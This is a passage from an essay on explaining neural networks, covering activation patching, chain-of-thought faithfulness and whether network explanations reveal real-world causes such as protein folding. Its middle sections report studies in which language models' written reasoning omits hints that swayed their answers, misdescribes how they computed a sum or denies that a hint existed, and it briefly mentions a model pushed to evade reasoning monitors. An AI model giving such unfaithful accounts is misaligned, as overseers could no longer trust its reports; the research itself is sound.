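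Suppose we give the refused applicant the required income of the applicant who owes €30,000, which is 4. According to the algorithm, the lender should now approve him, because he earns exactly that much. The matching change in the network is to set h2 to 0, which produces a score of 0.5, a refusal. So h2 carries the information needed to calculate the required income, but the network doesn't use it as a required income. The description "income left over after debt, minus twice the debt above €30,000", with its two terms matched to h1 and h2, correctly predicts the result of every such swap.

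This difference doesn't matter to the applicant, who can rely on the figure of €55,000, but it would matter to a developer who wanted to edit the network. If she believed that h2 held the required income and set it to 0 to lower the requirement to €40,000, the network would still refuse applicants with that income and €35,000 of debt.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, show how much the two kinds of faithfulness can differ. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures for it, four that sort the list and two that count to find duplicates, and built 100 networks for each. All 600 were at least 96% accurate. Accuracy did not indicate which procedure a network used, but a comparison of the networks' internal activations did. On a scale where 1 means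 that two networks are indistinguishable by this comparison, pairs that used different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting and a counting network averaged 0.01. Sun and Toneva knew which procedure each network used because they had built it in, but researchers who study ordinary trained networks do not know this.

Even step-by-step matching can be too easy to satisfy if the steps are vague. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) note that one can truthfully describe any component as "a mathematical function". They therefore require an explanation to be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct what each component does, within a stated margin of error. They also object to matching layer by layer, because engineers can often spread the same calculation over more or fewer layers.

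### When several mechanisms fit

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like these lead to a single explanation. They trained very small networks on simple logical tasks, so that they could check every candidate. One task was XOR, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There is more than one way to compute it:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
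- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The researchers tested two candidate algorithms in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons. Both had a perfect IIA of 1, and each could be mapped onto several different parts of the network. The researchers then reversed the process, first looking for circuits that compute XOR on their own and then interpreting the neurons in them. They found many circuits that computed XOR perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations.

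A neuron can have two readings because we have to decide which activations count as "true". If a neuron adds two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. It computes "A or B" if we count everything above 0 as true, and "A and B" if we count only 2 as true. Méloux and colleagues found that many such readings, though not all, fit into a consistent account of the whole network.

Méloux and colleagues call this non-identifiability. The objection is much stronger here than when Páez applied the idea to a network's weights, because the researchers had the weights and every activation, and the accepted tests still did not single out one algorithm.

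One reply is that some of this is redundancy. People have two kidneys, and if either would be enough, it makes no sense to ask which is the real one. Similarly, two circuits that can each compute XOR may both be at work in the network. But this reply doesn't cover cases where a single circuit has several interpretations.

Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists need different models of the same system for different purposes. This view is sensible in general, but it doesn't resolve the conflict that Méloux and colleagues found, because they kept the purpose and the method fixed.

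Méloux and colleagues also discuss a more practical reply, which is to accept more than one explanation as long as each lets us predict or control the network. This is enough for many uses. If two algorithms predict the same effects for every change a developer might make, she can use either, and if their predictions differ for some change, she can test that change. This is less satisfying for someone who wants to know how the network *really* computes XOR, and for that purpose the researchers consider stricter tests or combining several kinds of evidence.

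These networks were tiny, and nobody can check every candidate in a large one. A large model has to get many more inputs right, which rules out more algorithms, but it also has far more places where an algorithm might seem to fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has exactly one ideal explanation. Even if they are right, the results for XOR suggest that an explanation can pass the current tests without being the ideal one.

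### Which parts, and by what rules?

Before proposing a circuit, researchers have to decide what its parts are, which is also unsettled. If they give a sparse autoencoder more features, one feature may split into several narrower ones, and they have no agreed principle for deciding when to stop. Williams and colleagues think this looks like a failure only if we assume that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real level. Some researchers doubt that the parts are the best place to start. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) would explain networks by mathematical laws of training, as a kind of physics alongside the biology of circuits.

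In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) suggest treating the level of description as a hypothesis that evidence can overturn. They point to studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the components implementing it changed. In such a case, a list of components would describe only one version of the model, so the algorithm would be the better explanation. Pluralists can accept this, since it implies that some levels are better than others for a given question.

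Hu and colleagues complain more broadly that the field has no agreed rules for inferring a mechanism from an experimental result. They list several inferences that researchers make too easily. A network may contain information that it doesn't use, such as the required income in h2. A component may affect the output without having the function its label describes. Patching shows that h2 affects the refused applicant's score, but to show that it measures debt above €30,000, we would also have to vary his income and find that h2 stays the same.

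Interventions can mislead as well, because the rest of the system may react to them. When scientists briefly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song immediately gets worse, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. Language models can also partly compensate for a removed component, to a degree that varies by input. A small effect may therefore mean that the component was unimportant or that others compensated for its removal.

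To find out how parts depend on each other, researchers have to combine interventions. When neuroscientists briefly silenced a movement-planning area on one side of a mouse's brain, the area's activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover in time. The mechanism consists of two partly redundant halves that can restore each other, and either test alone would have given a poor idea of it. The loan network also required combined interventions, because only the double patch produced an approval.

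Hu and colleagues offer principles rather than new experiments, and neuroscientists developed their own standards in the course of their research, so a lack of agreed rules is no reason to dismiss the field. But without such rules, published mechanisms are hard to compare. Two teams could study the same network, do their experiments correctly, and report different mechanisms. One might patch the refused applicant's neurons with activations from someone with smaller debts, look only at the decision, and report that neither h1 nor h2 matters by itself. The other might use someone with a higher income and report that h1 alone determines the decision.

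## Does a language model's own account of its answer explain it?

Patching activations requires access to a network's internals. Asking a language model why it gave an answer seems to be an easier way to explain that answer, because anyone can do it and the reply is in plain English. Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

Suppose a lender uses a language model to assess the refused applicant, and the model outputs, "His income exceeds his debts by only €5,000, which leaves too little for repayments. Refuse." The first sentence could be a *cause* of the refusal, if the word "Refuse" depended on it. It could be a *report* of the causes, if the small gap between income and debts made the difference. Or it could be only a *justification*, a good argument for refusing him that would be equally good if the refusal had been based on his postcode.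 We can't tell which by reading it, and it may be more than one.

### What moved the judge

Philosophers of action distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of an act, from motivating reasons, which are the ones that moved the person to act. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of John, who fears he has caught a disease carried in the blood. He donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. There are good normative reasons for giving blood, such as helping patients. If John cited them to a friend, he would be justifying blood donation in general, but he wouldn't be explaining why he donated. (Nor would they justify what he did, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting patients at risk.)

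Donald Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it *for* that reason. He held that the reason for which someone acts is a cause of the act. He later added that the cause has to work in the right way. For example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His wish causes the man to fall, but he doesn't drop the man for that reason.

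Babic and colleagues point out that an appeal court usually reviews the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion without asking what really motivated her. Her opinion may be sound even if she is a former prosecutor who tends to favour the police. Reviewing her stated reasons is a sensible way to decide whether her ruling should stand, but it doesn't tell us why she ruled as she did.

We can use Davidson's point without deciding whether a language model has motives. We only have to ask whether the considerations in the text affected the answer.

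### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got this, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

The researchers traced the features behind the 95 and found that the model had used a different method. One pathway estimated the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to give "near 92". Another used only the last digits and worked like an entry in a lookup table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95.

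The schoolbook text came after the answer, so it can't have caused it. It justifies the answer, because anyone who follows the steps will get 95, but it misdescribes the model's method, even though both methods use the fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. The difference would matter to a developer looking for the source of a mistake. If the rough estimate fell from 92 to 88, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85. A developer who relied on the schoolbook account would take 85 for a forgotten carry and search for a step that the model may never perform.

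Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Its explanations imitate the ones people wrote in its training text about how people add, so they need not match the circuits it developed in training to add correctly.

### Reasoning that comes first

Text that comes before the answer is a better candidate for an explanation, because the model calculates the answer from that text as well as from the question. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples. One asked for the square root of 0.64, and the model's internal features showed it computing the square root of 64, as its text implied. Another asked for the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly. Its text referred to a calculator it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of any calculation, though they note that their method could have missed one.

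The third example used the same cosine, but the user mentioned having worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The model was going to multiply the cosine by 5, and its features showed it dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then wrote down as the cosine. When the researchers suppressed the features for "4" or "divide by 5", 0.8 became less likely. When they changed the suggested answer, the written reasoning changed to arrive at the new one. In the square root example, a different suggestion made no difference to the result. (In radians, the cosine is about 0.755, and five times that is about 3.8.)

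The written 0.8 may well have caused the final answer, since 0.8 times 5 is 4. So a chain of thought can cause an answer and still be inaccurate about where its steps came from. An explanation of the 4 that mentions only the cosine of 0.8 leaves out the most important part, the user's suggestion.

Researchers can also test whether a model's written reasoning causes its answer by editing that reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four tests that Lanham and colleagues devised in 2023. They asked for the answer without any reasoning, inserted mistakes into the reasoning, rephrased it, or replaced it with meaningless filler. The filler test recalls Davidson's climber. If filler works as well as the reasoning did, the reasoning may have helped only by giving the model more steps in which to calculate, with its content being irrelevant.

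In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps. They altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. Gemma-2-9B, a small model, then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases for school mathematics problems, 22.3% for exam questions on many subjects and 40.9% for a set of harder reasoning tasks. Its accuracy without tampering fell in the same order, from 86.5% to 74.8% to 57.9%.

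Those three figures aren't directly comparable, because Jia and Mu had changed numbers in the mathematics problems and inserted misleading sentences in the others. When they ran the missing combinations, misleading sentences carried through in only 6.5% of the school problems, while altered numbers carried through in 64.5% of a harder set of arithmetic problems. So task difficulty mattered much more than the type of alteration. A second small model showed the same pattern. In a third, which had learned from a model trained to reason at length, inserted errors carried through less often and difficulty made less difference.

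A low figure doesn't prove that the text had no effect. The model still has the question in its input and can redo a corrupted step. Sometimes it writes that the step was wrong, which it could hardly do if the text didn't affect it. In the school problems, though, the model explicitly corrected its reasoning in just 1.6% of cases, and mostly continued as if the reasoning had not been changed. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes other work that fits this result. That work found that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer, and that a model may keep producing reasoning long after its answer has settled.

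### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can also plant a cause and check whether it appears in the model's written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this method in 2023. They biased the models of the time by, for example, suggesting a wrong answer in the prompt or arranging the options in a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their written reasoning left out the cause.

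In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on models trained to reason at length. Young reports that when a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left the hint out was longer on average. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) mentions reports of models that used a hint but wrote that the question contained none.

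Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. The model switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 runs, and its reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. That rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relation to model size.

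The result also depended on the hint and on how Young counted. The last two columns show the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint, first as judged by another language model and then by a procedure that started with a keyword search. (The sixth hint, which only reordered the options, rarely changed an answer.)

| Hint | Judge model | Keyword procedure |
| --- | --- | --- |
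| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag gives this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap in the professor row can arise when a chain of thought mentions the hint without presenting it as the reason for the answer. For example, it might read, "The professor thinks it's B, but let me work it out," and then reach B through an argument about chemistry. A keyword search counts that as an acknowledgement. The judge model had to decide whether the reasoning *depended* on the hint, and here the stated reason for choosing B is the chemistry argument.

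DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test and 39% in Anthropic's, but the difference isn't evidence of progress, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge applied a broader definition, and the model may have changed. Some switches may also have been accidental, since any extra text can change a model's answer when it gives several answers similar probabilities.

The final answer, which is what an ordinary user sees, is often less informative than the reasoning. In a rougher count based on keywords, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the final answer only 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young takes this to mean that models suppress what their reasoning contains. That may be too strong, since a final answer is a summary and leaves things out. But someone who reads only the final answer will usually see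 a justification that omits what caused the answer. On the wider question of how far anyone can rely on written reasoning, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's is less useful for detecting misbehaviour than its predecessor's. The evidence came mainly from tests in which researchers pushed the model to evade monitoring.

### Shoppers and stockings

People also leave out causes when they explain their choices. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have influenced them, virtually everyone denied it.

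Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's accounts of what had influenced them were very similar to the guesses of observers who had only heard about the situation. They concluded that people often explain their choices by applying a common theory of why anyone would make such a choice, and that their explanations are right when the theory happens to be right.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran what amounts to the same comparison on language models, though they designed it to answer a different criticism. Tests with hints stop working once models no longer fall for the hints, so Mayne and colleagues measured how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers. They gave 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, questions such as whether a certain patient has heart disease. Other language models then predicted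 the answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions improve from 70% to 80% correct, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, every model's explanations improved predictions, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that such explanations also help people make predictions, though the size of the effect depended on the method used to construct the second question.

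Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. This reduced the gains by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The unrelated model's explanations therefore produced about nine tenths of the gain from the model's own, which is close to what Nisbett and Wilson found with their observers. Mayne and colleagues attribute the remaining tenth to privileged self-knowledge. This is possible, but the same tendency could also produce both the answers and the explanations. A model that tends to associate heart disease with age will write about age and answer accordingly, without inspecting anything inside itself.

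Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma about a car, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, so the four men died both times. The principle is a respectable normative reason for the first choice, but the second choice suggests that the model didn't make the first because of it.

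The stockings experiment shows that people often construct their explanations afterwards, so we shouldn't dismiss a model's explanations just because the model does the same. But the shoppers' explanations were wrong, and Nisbett and Wilson could show this only by comparing what the shoppers said with what had affected their choices. The hint experiments hold models to the same standard. The shoppers' mistakes seem to be a reason to trust people's accounts of themselves less, rather than to expect less of models.

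We have some reason to be stricter about a machine's account of its answer than about a person's. The common theory of why people choose things works fairly well because people resemble each other. A language model has learned that theory from human writing and applies it to itself, though it may add 36 and 59 in a way that people don't. Its account is also much easier to check than a person's, since a lender can run the same application again with one line changed.

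### The same answer by another route

The lender can use such changes to test the sentence about the €5,000. If the lender changes it to "€15,000, which leaves enough for repayments" and the model approves the loan, the sentence was a cause of the decision. If changing the debts on the application affects the decision but changing the postcode doesn't, the sentence was a correct report, at least on that point. If no change to the income or debts reverses the refusal but a change of postcode does, the sentence was only a justification.

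A language model's account of its answer explains the answer to the extent that the considerations in it made the difference the person is asking about. This can be so because the model worked through them in writing, or because the account correctly describes what happened inside the model. A good argument isn't enough to show this, because its quality depends on whether the answer follows from it, and the same answer can follow from many different arguments. For example, one can add 36 and 59 to get 95 by carrying, by combining an estimate with a last digit, or by counting up from 36.

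In most of these experiments the hint pointed to a wrong answer, so the argument for that answer had to contain a mistake, which a careful reader might notice. A model's use of a hint is harder to detect when the hint points to the right answer. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. Its reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A model that has picked up the right answer from a hint can produce a flawless proof of it, so checking every line won't reveal that it used the hint. If the model failed the same puzzle without the hint, that would suggest it had relied on the hint the first time. If it succeeded, we would know that it could solve the puzzle unaided, but not whether it had done so the first time.

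## Does explaining a network that predicts well explain the world it predicts?

Suppose the loan network had been trained, predicted defaults very well, and penalised debt above €30,000 more heavily than other debt. An auditor who discovered this could explain many refusals, but could not conclude that people default *because* their debts pass €30,000. Illness or divorce may cause both the debts and the defaults, and the auditor has looked only at the network.

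Scientists take this further step on purpose. They train a network on some phenomenon and then explain the network in order to learn about the phenomenon. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, find the practice in neuroscience, physics, economics and medicine, among other fields. They write f for the phenomenon, h* for the network and g* for the explanation:

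f ← h* ← g*

The explanation approximates the network, which in turn approximates the phenomenon. Reliability is how well the network's predictions match what happens, and faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the network. The scientist wants to know whether the network and the phenomenon share a structure, meaning that the network gets from input to output the way the world does. Oh and Jin argue that no amount of reliability and faithfulness can establish this.

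### Two ways to compute a fall

Without air resistance, a dropped stone falls 4.9 metres in the first second, 14.7 in the next and 24.5 in the third. Two networks could always predict the total distance correctly for any whole number of seconds, but calculate it differently. For three seconds, one adds 4.9 + 14.7 + 24.5 and the other multiplies 3 × 3 × 4.9, and both output 44.1 metres. We can suppose that somebody has explained each network perfectly.

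The adding network resembles the fall. Its running totals, 4.9 and 19.6, are the stone's positions after one second and after two. The multiplying network never calculates the 19.6. Yet the two networks score the same for reliability, because they make the same predictions, and for faithfulness, because each explanation correctly describes its network. A scientist who has the adding network and concludes that the stone falls farther in each second than in the one before is right, but if she had been given the multiplying network, equally good scores would have supported a false conclusion. Oh and Jin say her belief is true by luck and therefore isn't knowledge.

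She can settle the matter by measuring the stone's position after two seconds, but then her evidence comes from the stone rather than the network. Even the adding network contains nothing about *why* the stone speeds up. Oh and Jin make the same point about models that scientists build to match a known causal structure. The models match it because the scientists designed them to, and they may still work quite differently from the world below the level of detail the scientists specified.

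Their more worrying example starts from the COVID-19 networks that relied on markers at the edge of the X-ray. Testing exposed that fault because the networks did badly at new hospitals. Oh and Jin ask what would happen if patients' positioning matched their diagnosis at every hospital anyone could test. A network that used posture would then make the same predictions as one that used signs of disease, and data from more hospitals wouldn't distinguish them. A sick patient positioned like a healthy one would show which feature a network was using. If no such patient turns up, someone has to edit an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Either approach requires some prior knowledge about the disease.

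The argument seems right about mechanisms but a little too strong about causes, because Oh and Jin also count counterfactual relations as part of a phenomenon's structure. Suppose a network predicted correctly for every input, including inputs that experimenters had produced by interfering. It would have to predict no storm when someone forced the barometer's needle down in fine weather. A faithful account of what this network's output depends on would also describe what storms depend on, at least among its input variables. But such a network would have correctly predicted the results of a great many experiments, and real networks have mostly learned from records.

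Oh and Jin do accept explanations of networks as a source of hypotheses. A faithful explanation can suggest how a phenomenon *possibly* works, if independent theory or evidence makes the suggestion worth pursuing. Oh proposed something similar in his earlier defence of post-hoc methods, where an explanation of a network suggests a hypothesis that experiments then test.

### Is opacity the obstacle?

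Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that scientists worry too much about opacity. In her view, our understanding of a phenomenon is limited by link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

She begins with an easy-to-follow model, the economist Thomas Schelling's simulation of a neighbourhood. Two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard, and a coin moves if fewer than 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind. After enough moves the board is segregated. This shows how segregation *could* arise from fairly mild preferences. Whether it did arise that way in real cities depends on what people there wanted. Researchers found limited evidence about this only many years later, and tracking every coin or reading the simulation's code would not have helped answer the question.

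Sullivan then compares three deep networks that she considers equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles as melanoma or healthy. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so she thinks the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy. This applies at least to white skin, which nearly all the training photographs showed.

Another, called Deep Patient, predicts a wide range of diseases from medical records, including schizophrenia. It had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes. Its developers suspected this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so you can't infer much about a patient from the fact that they were tested. That suggests the network was relying partly on doctors' decisions to order tests. Sullivan concludes that Deep Patient provides hypotheses about disease but doesn't yet explain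 why a given patient falls ill.

The last network predicted from dating-site photographs whether people identified as gay or straight. With five pictures of each person, its AUC was 91% for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this to support a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But they noted that the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones in the womb. Other evidence also counted against the theory. Sullivan thinks this network gives no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from, although it is as accurate as many networks that scientists find useful.

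The comparison shows that opacity can't be the whole problem, since the three networks differ so much in what we can learn from them, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless. Radiologists know how COVID-19 looks in the lungs, so the link between X-rays and the disease was strong, yet the networks still used the markers. We need evidence that the particular network uses the features that matter, and someone has to investigate that network to get it. Sullivan partly accepts this. She says that modellers can use saliency maps to catch a network that relies on a snowy background, and she counts that as knowing the model at a high level. But many saliency maps look much the same for a network with random weights, so this safeguard is weaker than it seemed. Researchers have also gone on investigating melanoma networks, and the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) describes a method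 that combines generative AI with human expertise to find out which medically relevant factors the networks use and where they go wrong.

### What a forecaster would have to know

Beisbart approaches the question from the scientist's side. A scientist trains a network without knowing much about the subject, runs it once and gets a correct prediction, for instance of a thunderstorm. Does she now understand why the thunderstorm happened? Beisbart sets five conditions, worded so that people with different theories of explanation can accept them:

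- **E:** There is an explanation, meaning an argument that leads to the thunderstorm, contains no irrelevant information, and includes something like a law, a cause, a mechanism or a unifying pattern.
- **T:** The explanation is correct, or at least fits the data in the respects that matter most.
- **B1:** She accepts it.
- **B2:** She can reason with it, for example about what would have happened in drier air.
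- **J:** She is justified in accepting it.

His example is a set of networks from 2021 that forecast four weather variables for the whole globe, only slightly less well than a leading European model. One can restate a run of such a network as an argument: the weather now has certain values, and later weather depends on present weather in the way the network computes, so the weather will have the values the network forecasts. A good record of forecasts supports the second premise. But that premise is not a known law, and it doesn't mention a cause or describe a mechanism. It might break down into smaller premises that do, but somebody would have to study the network to find out.

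Conventional weather simulations are also too long to check by hand, but programmers built them from the equations of fluid motion, so we know that they contain laws. Beisbart therefore thinks the trouble with networks is that we lack a description of what they do in terms of air, heat and pressure, not that their calculations are long.

He concludes that the scientist typically doesn't understand why the storm occurred. Her network may contain the explanation, but she can't tell whether it does, so she can't accept that explanation or reason with it. She is like someone who trusts that a friend knows where the party is but doesn't know the address herself. This also partly answers Sullivan. Excellent evidence that a network tracks the correlations in medical records can leave little uncertainty about the link, but a doctor who uses the network may still have no idea why her patient is ill.

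Beisbart takes one possible answer to this problem seriously. If a network succeeded across an extremely broad range of cases, it would be hard to believe that it had learned nothing like the relevant laws. We would think differently about the network for falling stones if it also correctly predicted the tides and the motions of Jupiter's moons. This is probably the best reply to Oh and Jin as well. They show that reliability never guarantees a shared structure, but scientific evidence rarely guarantees anything, and broad success could still make a shared structure more likely. Beisbart has no objection in principle, but he thinks that present networks have too narrow a range, and that correlations may be enough for accurate predictions within it.

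### What repeated runs can add

Scientists can learn more by running a model many times. Beisbart discusses a study by Knüsel and Baumberger, who used a random forest trained on climate data. The model reproduced the observed rise in temperature only when its input included the effect of human greenhouse gas emissions, which suggests that emissions are at least part of the cause. This inference holds only if that input isn't a proxy for something missing from the data, and checking that requires already knowing a good deal about the climate. The comparison also doesn't show how emissions warm the planet. Beisbart accepts that models used in this way contribute to understanding.

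In another of his examples, researchers did extract a law from a network. Lemos and colleagues trained a network on observations of orbits in the solar system. They then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers, to values inside the network. The resulting formula was Newton's law of gravitation. Explaining the network produced a claim about the world, and the independent evidence for that claim is extremely strong.

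But the evidence existed centuries before the network, and so did much of the explanation. The researchers had designed the network so that certain connections represented forces between two bodies, and had built in Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out." That is fair, but the result is still a useful test of the method, because it shows that symbolic regression can find the right formula in a case where we already know it. It is weaker evidence that the method would work in subjects where nobody knows which laws to build in.

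### AlphaFold and how proteins fold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and what it does in the body depends largely on that shape. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains, researchers test such systems every two years in a blind contest, where entrants predict structures that have not yet been published. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 was far more accurate than any earlier system. AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins combine with other molecules, such as DNA and drugs.

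Biologists also wanted to know how the chain gets into its shape. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. It can't go through them all, because the decisive steps in folding usually take between milliseconds and seconds. *How Do Proteins Fold?* (2025) describes two main answers. In the funnel model, a chain can take many routes, all leading downhill in energy towards the final shape. In the foldon model, it passes through distinct intermediate stages, each built on the one before. Both models are compatible with the same final shape, so a perfect prediction of that shape doesn't favour either.

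AlphaFold also predicts the shape using information that plays no part in the protein's folding. Griffié, Shashkova and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction*, trace its success largely to comparisons between the sequences of related proteins. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, so two positions that vary together across many species are probably neighbours. The comparison is excellent evidence about the shape, but it can't be what brings the two amino acids together when a chain folds in a cell. The case closely fits Oh and Jin's argument, because AlphaFold is very reliable but can't arrive at the shape the way the protein does.

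According to Griffié and colleagues, a predicted structure doesn't show the order in which the parts form, the intermediate shapes and how long they last, or the speed of folding. It also doesn't show whether the chain will fold properly in a cell, where other molecules help it fold, or misfold and clump, as some proteins do in Alzheimer's disease.

*Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics* (2025) describes a protein sequence for which researchers had recorded two shapes, the normal folded one and another that occurs while the cell is still making the protein. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, AlphaFold 2's prediction scored 0.95 against the normal shape and 0.22 against the other, which is close to random. The prediction had a high confidence score and was correct for the finished protein.

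Perhaps explaining AlphaFold would help where its predictions don't. In *Two Stages of Folding*, Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) studied three such networks, including OpenFold, a faithful copy of AlphaFold 2. Each has a middle section of 48 blocks, which carries one description of the individual amino acids and another of every pair. The researchers recorded a network's activations while it processed a protein containing a hairpin (two strands side by side, joined by a turn), then patched them in while it processed a protein with a coil in that place. They also did the reverse. When they patched both descriptions in every block, the donor protein's shape appeared in about 40% of roughly 10,000 attempts.

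Lu and colleagues then took the successful cases and patched one block at a time. Patching the description of single amino acids worked only in about the first eight blocks. In two of the networks, patching the description of pairs began to work at around block 25. The early blocks pass on chemical information such as electric charge, and the late ones hold something like a map of distances. To test the role of charge, they altered the activations so that the two halves of a coiled region appeared to have opposite charges, and hairpins formed. Giving both strands of a real hairpin the same charge drove them apart.

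Only part of this finding has independent support as a claim about proteins. Chemists already knew that opposite charges on facing strands help to hold hairpins together, but there is no independent evidence that charge acts first and geometry follows when a protein folds. Block 30 comes after block 5 in the calculation, but nothing links either block to a moment in the folding of a protein chain. That all three networks show the same two stages is weak evidence for this order in proteins, because their developers trained them all to predict finished shapes, and that task may itself favour the order.

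Researchers disagree about how much AlphaFold has learned beyond the final shapes of proteins. The title of *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes* (2026) states one view. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) cites opposing work that found AlphaFold's predictions for proteins with two folds come from memorised structures. Either way, claims about folding will need tests on proteins. Those tests are improving, and experimenters can now pull on a single molecule and follow it as it folds.

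AlphaFold can still help with explanation. A biologist can explain why a drug binds to one protein and not to another by citing the shape of the binding site, which AlphaFold may have predicted. The network's output is then part of the explanation, and nobody needs to know how the network produced it.

### Proofs that are correct and don't explain

A sceptic can always doubt whether AlphaFold's next prediction will be right. A mathematical proof that a computer has checked line by line leaves almost no such doubt, but it may still not explain why the theorem is true.

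We can prove in two ways that n³ − n is divisible by 6 for every whole number n. The first proof checks the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, for which the expression equals 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, all divisible by 6. These six cases are enough because whether n³ − n is divisible by 6 depends only on the remainder when we divide n by 6. The second proof rewrites the expression as (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), the product of three consecutive whole numbers. One of them is divisible by 3 and at least one is even, so their product is divisible by 6.

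A computer can verify both proofs, and both are valid deductions from true premises. But after checking remainders, it still looks like a coincidence that all six cases work out. The proof with three factors shows where the 6 comes from. It also suggests, correctly, that the product of four consecutive numbers is always divisible by 24. Somebody who had only checked remainders would have to check 24 new cases to find that out.

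Philosophers have argued about computer proofs since the 1970s, when mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. The program went through far more cases than a person could check by hand. Thomas Tymoczko held that humans can't survey such a proof, and Paul Teller replied that they can, with the computer's help. Beisbart considers the same reply for neural networks, that a scientist could use the network itself to work out what would happen under other conditions. He objects that the understanding would then belong to the scientist and the computer together, but the question was whether the scientist herself understands.

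His objection seems right for proofs too, but mathematicians can keep working after they find a long proof. Once they know that the theorem is true, they can look for a proof like the one with three factors without the risk of working for years on a false claim.

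## If a system is reliable enough, is an explanation still needed?

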